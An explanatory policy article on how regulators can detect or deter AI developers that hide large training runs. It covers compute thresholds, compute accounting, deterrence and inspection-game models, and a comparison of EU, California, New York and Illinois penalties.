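# Penalties or Proof: How Regulators Can Guard Against Unreported AI Training Runs

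## What is an unreported training run, and why is it hard to rule out?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. Some laws require developers to report their largest runs to a regulator, on the theory that these tend to produce the most capable and possibly the most dangerous models. An unreported run is one that a developer was legally required to report but left out entirely. Even if every report a regulator receives is truthful, the regulator can't tell from those reports whether another run took place.

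### Training compute and reporting thresholds

The models that these laws target consist largely of parameters, which are numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes data. Most of this computation usually happens in pre-training, when the model processes a huge and varied body of text or other material. Fine-tuning, which comes later and adapts the model for particular uses, has typically needed far less. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, is the car's speed.

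A developer can estimate the total before the run begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommend a simple formula for most cases:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text the model reads, often whole words or parts of words. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four more to work out how to correct it. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent.

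One can also estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they ran at 40 percent of peak, the middle of the range Erben and colleagues give for language models, the run would have taken about 67 days.

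A reporting threshold is the amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that October, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked the order. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists laws and bills in several states that tie duties to compute or to its cost.

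Compute is a rough guide to danger because better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. For this reason, the law journal article would treat a compute threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny. A small run may matter a great deal and still fall outside the reporting duty, but that would be a gap in the law rather than concealment.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and projects that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Those counts cover only models that developers have announced, so they miss any model that a company trains and keeps to itself. When a developer discloses neither the model's size nor the hardware, Epoch AI infers the compute from scores on standard tests, which is possible only if the company publishes the scores or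 outsiders can test the model.

### Understating a run and hiding one

Erben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-compliance. In the first, a developer declares a run but understates its compute, perhaps so that it appears to fall below the threshold. In the second, the developer never mentions the run. Both can free a company from the same duties, but in the second case the developer hasn't told the regulator that the run exists.

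Suppose a company declares a model and reports its training compute as 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, when the real figure was 3 × 10²⁵. The regulator can examine the model and challenge the figure by demanding two estimates, one based on parameters and another based on hardware. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods normally agree to within a factor of two, so they would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. The understatement in this example is less than fourfold and might pass. They also concede that the method would not detect outright fraud, since the company supplies the inputs to both estimates and can make them match. But the regulator still knows which run to ask about. If the company had never declared the model, the regulator would have no estimates to compare.

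It is not always easy to distinguish a hidden run from an honest disagreement about what must be counted. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model) towards a model's total. Erben and colleagues would exclude most of it, because the data remains useful for other projects and the compute used to produce it is hard to trace. Some developers may also be moving towards continuous training, in which compute builds up over months with no obvious start or finish. A company that interprets the rules in its own favour could fail to report a run while sincerely believing that it didn't have to.

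Nuclear inspectors have used a similar distinction for decades, and the debate about AI has adopted their terms. *Correctness* means that what a party declared is true, and *completeness* means that it declared everything reportable. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should serve to verify both properties (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, inspectors had historically begun with the correctness of a state's first report, and nobody can deal effectively with the "completeness problem" without a high level of cooperation from the state.

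Even where it has wider access, the IAEA has often not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's conclusions for 137 states that had accepted an additional protocol giving it that access. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 2024. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared material and activities.

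### Why one record is never enough

A developer can support a declared run with a single good record, such as a log showing which chips worked on which model and when. No comparable record can show that a run did not happen, because every log the developer hands over is consistent with a further run on other machines, or on the same machines in another month. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence of several kinds to show that it lacks one.

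There is a way around this difficulty because chips are physical objects in limited supply. If a developer can account for everything its chips did over a year, they had no time to do anything else. Harack and colleagues point out that the larger the share of activity inspectors can tie to permitted work, the smaller any hidden activity can be. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer can use this method, called compute accounting, to show that it never crossed a threshold. The developer verifies all the workloads in its data centres, shows that none of them contributed to a run above the threshold, and shows that together they add up to the centres' full capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes less exhaustive options. The developer can account for a large enough portion of the chip-hours,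 or show that certain chips can't take part in a large run, for instance because the links between small groups of them are too slow.

A rough calculation suggests that a company with many chips would have to account for nearly all of their computing time to rule out an unreported run. Take a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a mixed stock of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. xAI had that many H100s at a single site by July 2024. Running at 40 percent of peak, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy them for just under three days, or 0.8 percent of the year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP for about 29 days, or 8 percent. An account that leaves 1 percent of the chips' time unexplained therefore cannot rule out the smaller run, though it could rule out the larger one. The more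 chips a company owns, the smaller the share of their time a given run takes up, and the more complete the account has to be.

### Known data centres and unknown ones

All of this assumes that the regulator knows where the chips are. The framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this problem. The paper is mainly about treaties between states, but the party proving its compliance can also be a private company. Owners and users of large AI clusters would have to declare the clusters and what they do with them, and verifiers would check whether those declarations are correct and complete.

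For declared uses, inspectors ask whether the work happened as described and whether it followed the rules. For undeclared uses, the framework sets two tasks:

- **Known data centres:** show that no large piece of work on a declared cluster is missing from the declarations.
- **Unknown data centres:** show that no large cluster has escaped declaration, whether it sits inside a facility that inspectors already know, stands alone somewhere else, or consists of many chips that one owner has scattered over several places.

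The first task is difficult bookkeeping, but the inspector has an address, a count of the machines and somebody to question. The second task is a search with no obvious end point. Harack and colleagues add that secret chip production could make an account of all known chips misleading, although a country can't use the money and skilled labour it spends on known chip factories for hidden ones.

A developer might record a training run as inference, the everyday work of running a finished model for customers. Baker and colleagues would class that as a false declaration, so strictly it is a failure of correctness, but it also leaves the run off the regulator's list. To establish that the list is complete, a regulator therefore has to check whether the records of work that the developer says was not training are true.

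Strong checks in one place do not make up for weak checks in another, because a developer intent on hiding a run will choose the least risky route. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance at the weakest point. Flawless records from every known data centre help little if nobody is looking for unknown ones. A developer could also split the work, doing half in unexplained hours at a known site and half on an undeclared cluster, with each half too small to attract notice. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit. They also describe six layers of checks, from features built into chips to interviews with staff, that could each cover the whole problem.

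### Two strategies

Regulators have two broad ways to respond. One is *deterrence by penalty*, which means preventing concealment by making its expected punishment exceed its expected gain. This includes heavy fines, rewards for whistleblowers, and the prospect that the truth will come out later. The strategy suits what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Its success depends largely on the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers a concealed run and traces it to the developer within a stated time.

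*Technical assurance* is evidence from records, audits, inspections or hardware that no unreported run took place. It is part of what the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls verification, the ability of one party to attest to what another has done.

In practice the strategies overlap. Inspections deter cheating because people who expect to be caught are less likely to try it, and regulators need some way to discover violations before they can penalize them. But with penalties alone, a regulator can honestly say only that developers had good reason to report, while assurance that works lets it say that they did report, and perhaps say so in time to stop a dangerous project. Discovering a violation early enough to prevent the harm is called timely detection, which a fine imposed three years later does not provide.

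People who favour penalties can point out that societies rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. A tax office takes signed returns, checks some of them and punishes the lies it finds, without making each taxpayer prove that they have no secret bank account. Demanding more of AI developers would be unusual and could harm them, since a full account of their computing would touch on their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues, who want verification to succeed, warn that without restraint it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. The Biological Weapons Convention is a partial precedent in international law, since states joined it even though it has no verification protocol.

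A rule that nobody can check constrains only the companies that choose to follow it. A company that reports its run takes on scrutiny and delay, while a rival that conceals its run avoids both and may pull ahead. Baker and colleagues observe that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to neglect risks that fall on others, and that malicious companies may care little about rules that nobody enforces. The problem is worse in negotiations between rival states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that the rules China and the United States can even discuss will depend largely on whether each can verify them, particularly where covert evasion would bring a strategic advantage. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states refused to conclude until they had solved the problem of verification, a process that took decades.

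Harack and colleagues explain the contrast between the two treaties partly by the stakes. The great powers doubted that a secret biological programme would seriously threaten their security, so they accepted not knowing whether one existed. They saw chemical weapons as more useful in war. The tax office's approach looks adequate if a missed training run gives a competitor a slightly better chatbot. The approach is much harder to defend if the run could produce a model that helps someone build a weapon. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different runs in mind.

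## When does a penalty make hiding a run irrational?

The economic theory of deterrence largely begins with a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker. In that essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), he assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. This is probably more true of companies with lawyers and accountants than of burglars.

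### The basic condition

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to report a training run. Let G be its gain from hiding the run, F the penalty if the regulator catches it, and p the probability of detection. G includes only what the developer gains by staying silent, such as an earlier release or freedom from scrutiny. It is usually much less than the value of the model, because the developer could have trained the same model openly. F includes the fine and all other losses from being caught, such as lost customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar calculation for data protection law, in which a company complies if compliance costs less than the detection probability times the fine plus any further loss.

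If the developer keeps G even when the regulator catches it, it receives G for certain and pays F with probability p. On average, hiding the run is worth G − pF, so the penalty deters when

pF > G

A developer that would gain $400 million by hiding a run and face a $1 billion penalty if caught would lose money on average by hiding it once p, the probability of being caught, exceeds 40 percent.

If the regulator also confiscates the gain, the developer has G only when nobody finds out. Hiding the run is then worth (1 − p)G − pF, which is negative when

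p > G / (F + G)

In the example, the threshold falls to 400/1,400, or about 29 percent. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for auditing companies that fine-tune models for customers, derives an equivalent condition. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reaches the same threshold for a state tempted to break an arms control treaty.

At a detection probability of 35 percent, a developer that would keep its gain even if caught expects to come out $50 million ahead by hiding the run, while one that would forfeit the gain expects to lose $90 million. The cryptography paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) makes the same point about bank robbers, who have less to fear if they can keep the money after an arrest.

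A regulator can often confiscate revenue and might order a company to delete a model. But it can't make engineers forget what they learned from the run, or give competitors back the months they spent behind. If the regulator can recover only half of the gain, the threshold in the example is about 33 percent.

Both conditions assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Becker shows that a risk-averse offender responds more to a proportional increase in the penalty, while a risk-seeking one responds more to the same increase in the chance of conviction. A start-up that will fail unless it catches up with its rivals may be risk-seeking because it has little to lose. Also, p is the developer's own estimate when it decides whether to hide the run, so detection methods it doesn't know about won't deter it, even if they would catch it.

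### Discovery takes time

Someone may discover a hidden run years later, after employees leave, auditors return, or evidence turns up. Suppose the chance of discovery is 15 percent each year, independent of earlier years. The chance that the run stays hidden for n years is 0.85ⁿ, so the chance that someone has discovered it by then is 1 − 0.85ⁿ. The table shows how this chance grows, along with the expected value of the $1 billion penalty.

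| Years since the run | Chance of discovery so far | Expected penalty | Expected penalty, discounted at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | $150 million | $136 million |
| 2 | 28% | $278 million | $242 million |
| 3 | 39% | $386 million | $323 million |
| 4 | 48% | $478 million | $386 million |
| 5 | 56% | $556 million | $435 million |

The chance of discovery passes the 29 percent threshold in the third year if the regulator confiscates the gain, or the 40 percent threshold in the fourth if the developer keeps it. So a modest annual chance can add up to a deterrent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a similar example, in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in a checked control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and about 69 percent over three.

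The formula overstates the chance of discovery if the years are not independent. An auditor who misses a data centre because it appears on no list will probably miss it again the next year. In the extreme case, 15 percent of hidden runs leave evidence that somebody will find within a year, and the rest leave none. The chance of discovery after ten years is then 15 percent, the same as after one.

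A late penalty also deters less than an early one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) describes professional criminals as comparing the present value of their expected returns and costs, as anyone choosing an occupation might. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year treats a $1 billion fine due in four years as about $683 million today. In the table, discounting lowers the expected penalty after four years from $478 million to $386 million, which is less than the $400 million gain. The expected penalty now exceeds the gain only after five years.

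Some companies would not be deterred however many years the regulator kept looking. Even if it looked forever, the expected penalty would be worth only 0.15/(0.15 + r) of its full value, where r is the company's discount rate. That comes to $600 million at a rate of 10 percent, but $375 million at 25 percent. A developer with the higher rate would hide the run if it expected to keep the gain. Charging interest from the date of the offence would solve this problem, but only if the company still exists and can pay.

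### Companies that can't pay

Legal scholars call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full penalty, and the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 for an accident. That person will act as if the liability were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can't lose more than it has.

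Suppose the developer in the running example has assets of $300 million. Its effective penalty is then $300 million, whatever penalty the law sets. If it keeps its $400 million gain, it ends up $100 million ahead even when caught, so no probability of detection is high enough to deter it. If the regulator can take the gain as well, the threshold is 400/700, or about 57 percent, nearly twice the threshold for a company that can pay the full penalty.

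Whether the 57 percent threshold applies depends on what form the gain takes. It applies if the gain is cash in the company's account, because a court can seize that along with everything else. But the court may be unable to reach the gain if the company has already paid it out to shareholders, or if it is expertise that employees can take to their next job.

The problem is still milder for a reporting duty than for many kinds of accident. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, so even a careful company may face a bill it can't pay. Under a negligence rule, it owes nothing if it took proper care. Shavell finds that the negligence rule gives stronger incentives, and that companies begin to take full care before they own enough to cover the harm they might cause. A reporting duty is more like the negligence rule, because a developer can avoid the penalty by filing a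 report. In the example, a developer that keeps its gain and faces a 50 percent chance of detection would need more than $800 million in assets for the penalty to deter it, however much damage its model might do.

Regulators could require developers to hold enough assets or insurance before they start. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve incentives but may also keep parties with few assets out of worthwhile activities. For AI, that could mean excluding small developers who pose no unusual danger. Insurance also helps only if the insurer can observe how carefully the customer behaves, and an insurer would have the same difficulty as the regulator in learning whether a developer has hidden a run. A deposit held by a third party would avoid this problem because the money is available whether or not anyone has monitored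 the developer.

### Why not just raise the fine?

Becker's analysis seems to let regulators replace most inspections with larger fines. Inspections use money and people, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Becker concludes that, for risk-neutral offenders, society would lose least by letting the chance of conviction fall almost to zero and raising the fine to compensate. A $40 billion fine with a 1 percent chance of detection carries the same expected penalty as a $1 billion fine with a 40 percent chance, and it would need far fewer inspectors.

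Few developers could pay $40 billion, so the judgment-proof problem already rules out a penalty that large in most cases. It would also weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a smaller offence instead of a larger one. Stigler observes that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If leaving out a run just above the reporting threshold would ruin a company, it has little reason to avoid hiding one ten times larger or destroying the evidence once an investigation begins. Stigler proposes making both the penalty and the chance of detection rise with the seriousness of the offence, which is easier if the penalty for the smallest offence is below the maximum.

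The larger the fine, the more a mistake matters. Some honest developers will misread the counting rules for synthetic data or continuous training, and a regulator will sometimes wrongly accuse a company that read them correctly. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces the advantage of staying honest. Suppose a developer that reports everything still faces a probability q of paying the fine by mistake. What deters it from cheating is only the difference between the two risks, so the condition becomes

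(p − q)F > G

If q, the rate of wrongful punishment, is 5 percent, the threshold in the example rises from 40 to 45 percent. The $40 billion scheme deters nobody if the detection probability and q are both 1 percent, because honest and dishonest companies then expect the same fine.

The regulator must also be willing to impose the penalty. A government may hesitate to bankrupt a company whose models its hospitals or armed forces use. Baker and colleagues note that when one state responds to another's serious violation, measures such as sanctions hurt both sides, so the ideal threat is one that nobody has to carry out. Such a threat works only if the other side believes it. If developers expect the regulator to settle for half of a $1 billion penalty, F is effectively $500 million, and the detection probability has to exceed 80 percent.

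### The inspection game

The analysis so far treats p as fixed, but the regulator chooses how often to inspect, and its choice may depend on how much cheating it expects. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) calls overlooking this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. He contrasts someone without an umbrella, deciding whether to stay at home because it will probably rain, with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed. Unlike the rain, the police may respond to what people do.

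Game theorists study this situation with the inspection game. In the version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), each inspection costs the inspector k and always uncovers an offence if there is one. The inspector then receives a reward r, and the offender keeps the gain but pays the penalty. If every developer reported honestly, the regulator would stop paying for inspections. Developers would then start hiding runs, and inspections would become worthwhile again.

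The game therefore has no equilibrium in which each side always does the same thing. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. The regulator inspects just often enough that developers gain nothing on average from hiding a run, and developers hide runs just often enough that inspections break even:

inspection rate = G / F

concealment rate = k / r

The concealment rate depends on neither the gain nor the penalty. Suppose the regulator pays $2 million per inspection and values catching a hidden run at $20 million. With the $1 billion penalty, it inspects 40 percent of the time and developers hide runs 10 percent of the time. If the legislature raises the penalty to $4 billion, the regulator saves money by inspecting only 10 percent of the time, but developers still hide runs 10 percent of the time.

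*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) concludes that a government that wants less crime should change the incentives of the police rather than raise penalties. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection to $1 million would halve the concealment rate to 5 percent. Better record-keeping rules might lower the cost that much by making each inspection quicker. A regulator that announces enormous fines but inspects only when it suspects something is relying on the fines, which don't affect the concealment rate in this model.

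Inspectors can come under pressure to cut inspections that don't cover their costs. Avenhaus recounts a 1997 complaint by Munich's treasurer that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In Avenhaus's version of the game, the best inspection rate equals the fare divided by the fine. Munich's figures roughly matched that, so fines should have just covered the cost of inspection. They fell short partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before any tickets were checked. A treasurer might respond to the shortfall by cutting the number of inspectors, but inspectors would also collect no fines if all passengers expected a check and paid.

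Some researchers dispute that penalties are useless in this game. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a study of tax evasion, argues that the players' payoffs are not independent and that the equilibrium in which both sides randomise is a misleading guide to rational behaviour. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), people in laboratory experiments did inspect less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the equilibrium predicts.

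Ishikawa and Fontanari replace the perfectly rational players with finite groups of people who copy whoever is doing better. In their simulations, high penalties suppress crime, and so do light ones close to the gain, while intermediate penalties carry the greatest risk that offenders take over. When inspectors are extremely scarce, the size of the penalty again makes no difference. The simulations show that the "no effect" result is fragile, but their findings depend on the imitation rule, and it isn't obvious that AI companies learn by imitation.

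The regulator can also change the game by announcing a strategy in advance and sticking to it, which makes it the "leader" in the terms of *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995). In the example, the regulator might commit to inspecting 41 percent of developers every year, whatever it finds. Hiding a run would then lose a developer $10 million on average, so a rational developer would report. With commitment, larger penalties do help, because a $4 billion penalty would let the regulator commit to a rate only slightly above 10 percent.

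Successful inspections find nothing, so they look like a waste of money. To make the regulator's commitment to inspect credible, the legislature would probably have to fix the number of inspections or their budget beforehand. The regulator should announce the inspection rate but not the targets, or it will have the same trouble as the ticket inspectors in Munich.

### Developers that cheat only when they expect to escape

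Cryptographers reached a similar idea while looking for more efficient ways for parties who distrust one another to compute something together without revealing their private data. Earlier researchers had usually assumed either that everyone follows the rules but snoops on what they see, or that some parties may do anything at all. The first assumption is often too optimistic, and protecting against the second case takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert adversary as a more realistic model of many companies and governments.

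Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε. A protocol (a set of rules for the exchange) has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest parties detect any successful cheating with probability at least ε. In one of their protocols, a party sends two scrambled copies of a program and the other party opens one at random to check it. Someone who tampers with one copy has an even chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. Sending ten copies raises it to 9/10. A cheater may still succeed and do damage, but runs a known risk of being caught.

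The deterrence factor plays the same role as p in Becker's condition. In the running example, a value of 1/2 would deter the developer whether or not the developer keeps the gain. The model appeals to people who design checks for AI because a regulator doesn't need a system that makes hidden runs impossible, as long as developers fear discovery enough.

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the idea in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The proposed system is for rival states and assumes that each may be colluding with its own companies. Devices attached to the network cables in a data centre record evidence of what the chips do. The inspecting side receives only cryptographic fingerprints of that evidence, but can later pick some at random and require the owner to produce the matching data for analysis inside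 the facility. Cankaya argues that random sampling and several overlapping checks can deter a covert party at far lower cost than an openly hostile one, because a covert party is in trouble if it is detected even once, while an openly hostile one could attack the system as often as it liked.

A small number of random checks can give inspectors a good chance of catching a hidden run. For the company with 100,000 H100s, a run at the European threshold takes up about 0.8 percent of the year. If inspectors checked 100 randomly chosen moments in the year, and could recognise the run whenever they landed on it, they would catch it about 55 percent of the time. Sixty-four checks would be enough to reach the 40 percent threshold. Random checks are also more likely to catch larger offences. According to *ReplayAudit*, if an auditor samples 10 of 200 records at random, the penalty has to exceed 19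 times the gain to deter a company from falsifying one record, but only 1.45 times the gain if the company would have to falsify ten.

These figures apply only to machines that inspectors know about, and they assume that the company can't tell in advance which attacks will work. Cankaya acknowledges that an attacker could build a replica of the system, practise on it in secret, and attempt only the attacks that had proved reliable. The attacker would still have to defeat every layer at once, but the probability of detecting its chosen attack could be much lower than the designers claimed. The model also doesn't cover anyone who is indifferent to later punishment.

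### False alarms and excuses

An obvious objection is that machines go wrong. When a check fails, the inspector learns only that two numbers don't match. Cankaya lists several innocent explanations, including a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory and analysis software that misjudges an unusual case. If a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction, getting caught is less frightening. But if inspectors treat every fault as a deliberate violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

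AI computations sometimes produce mismatched results even when nobody has cheated. The tests in *ReplayAudit* ran the same matrix multiplications on two kinds of processor, which add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Between 0.04 and 0.2 percent of the results differed. In a separate test with exact whole-number arithmetic, all of the nearly 17 million results matched. Exact arithmetic can therefore remove some of the doubt about whether a mismatch is innocent, at least for calculations that suit it.

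Even a fairly accurate check may flag more honest companies than dishonest ones, because most companies are honest. Suppose 5 out of 100 developers hide a run, and a check flags half of them and, by mistake, 5 percent of the others. It will flag two or three cheats and about five honest companies, so a flagged company that blames a malfunction will usually be telling the truth. If half of the flagged cheats escape with that excuse, the detection probability falls from 50 to 25 percent, below both thresholds in the running example.

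Inspectors who demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm will miss more real violations. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a test that never raises a false alarm also never detects anything. The inspector does best by accepting a certain rate of false alarms, announcing it, and committing to it. The inspected state then has reason to comply, even though it knows it will sometimes face a false accusation.

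To deal with excuses, Aumann and Lindell require a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning that it almost never labels an honest party a cheat. Otherwise, they point out, anyone who was caught could blame an anomaly in the protocol. They also consider a party that stops halfway through and says its computer crashed. They answer that everyone can save their inputs and messages to disk as they go, so an honest party can restart and carry on. A crash that also destroys the disk at the critical moment would be highly suspicious.

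A regulator could apply the same reasoning to training records. If the law requires developers to keep backup copies of their logs and makes a missing log a violation in itself, losing one is no longer a useful excuse. Some honest companies would be penalized for losing their records, but they could protect themselves fairly cheaply by making another copy.

Cankaya argues that the two sides must agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches that remain ambiguous. They would first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They would also agree on a sequence of increasingly detailed disclosures, which must always end by attributing the mismatch to either technical error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, or demand more intrusive checks on a narrow set of machines.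 If the doubt persisted, it could demand a temporary pause of the computing cluster or impose a partial penalty.

It may also be unclear who is responsible, since many developers rent chips from cloud companies. Baker and colleagues propose reporting duties here too. A cloud provider is likely to notice a violation on its own machines before an outside inspector does, so failing to report one suggests it was complicit.

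This procedure is still an outline, and Cankaya asks other experts what would satisfy both sides. Two rival states may never agree on who decides whether a mismatch was malicious. A domestic regulator has an easier task, because it can demand documents, question employees under oath and leave the final decision to a court. But the investigation needs to finish within a reasonable time. If a developer can keep an inquiry open for four years, the delay cuts the present value of its $1 billion penalty by almost a third at a 10 percent discount rate.

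## Are today's penalties large enough?

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act is unusual among European and American laws in requiring developers to notify a regulator when a training run is very large. The American state laws use a compute threshold mainly to determine which companies and models they cover, and then require safety plans, reports on released models and reports of serious accidents. This difference matters as much as the size of the fines, because regulators cannot fine a company for omitting a report that the law doesn't require.

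### What each law requires

The AI Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can fall well before training ends. According to the European Commission's page reproducing *Article 52*, the two weeks can start as soon as it becomes known that a model will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A developer normally sets its compute budget in advance, so it may know this early. The provider can argue in its notice that the model shouldn't be subject to the stricter rules. If the Commission learns of a model it wasn't notified about, it can also designate that model as subject to those rules.

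*Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers negligent as well as intentional breaches, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a company meant to hide anything. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Since enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

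The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it does not require them to announce the run. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

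A large company that trained a model in secret would therefore break the California law only indirectly, for instance by leaving the model's risk assessments out of its summaries or by ignoring its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum was $10 million in an earlier draft, according to a California Assembly analysis. The penalty applies only to companies above the revenue threshold. A smaller developer that crosses the compute threshold has some duties under the law, but the law sets no fine for ignoring them.

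New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law, with tighter deadlines for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have broken it yet. The final penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, though some accounts still give the original $10 million and $30 million. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file required disclosures.

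Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. It adds two requirements, according to a comparison of the laws that the AI evaluation group METR updated in July 2026. A large developer will need a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, or it may face a penalty of $1,000 a day. From 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed the required procedures. An auditor might find an undeclared model, but the law doesn't require the company to account for everything its chips did.

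The closest federal precedent is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which directed the government to collect reports from companies on their largest training runs. A June 2026 executive order provides only for a voluntary framework, under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026).

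### What the maximum fines would deter

The table applies the deterrence condition to a developer that has worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year and would gain $400 million, as in the earlier examples, by hiding a run. It uses the largest fine the developer could face under each law. The last column assumes that the authorities also take back the whole gain. The row for six violations in California is based on a hypothetical company that used a secret model for a year, left it out of four quarterly summaries, broke its own framework and made one misleading public statement.

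| Law | Maximum fine | Detection probability needed if the developer keeps the gain | If it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 67% | 40% |
| California, one violation | $1 million | No probability is enough | 99.8% |
| California, six violations | $6 million | No probability is enough | 98.5% |
| New York, first violation (from 2027) | $1 million | No probability is enough | 99.8% |
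| New York, later violation (from 2027) | $3 million | No probability is enough | 99.3% |
| New York or Illinois, a year without a required disclosure (from 2027) | $365,000 | No probability is enough | 99.9% |

Only the European fine could deter this developer by itself, and only if the developer thought it had about a two-in-three chance of being caught. The developer earns enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 26 minutes, and the state fines are so small that a company certain it would be caught would still profit from the violation.

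The result depends heavily on how much the company gains by staying silent, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If silence saves it only $2 million in legal work and delay, the European fine deters it even if the chance of detection is only 0.3 percent. California's fine for a single violation wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, but the fines for all six together would at a 33 percent chance. Companies that gain little from silence will probably report anyway. Penalties matter most when reporting could make a company lose its lead over a rival or prompt the regulator to stop a project.

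The European fine is capped at three percent of annual revenue, or about eleven days' sales. If hiding a run is worth more than that to a developer, and the developer keeps the gain after being caught, the fine is too small to deter it, even if detection is certain. A few months' lead over competitors could easily be worth more than eleven days' sales.

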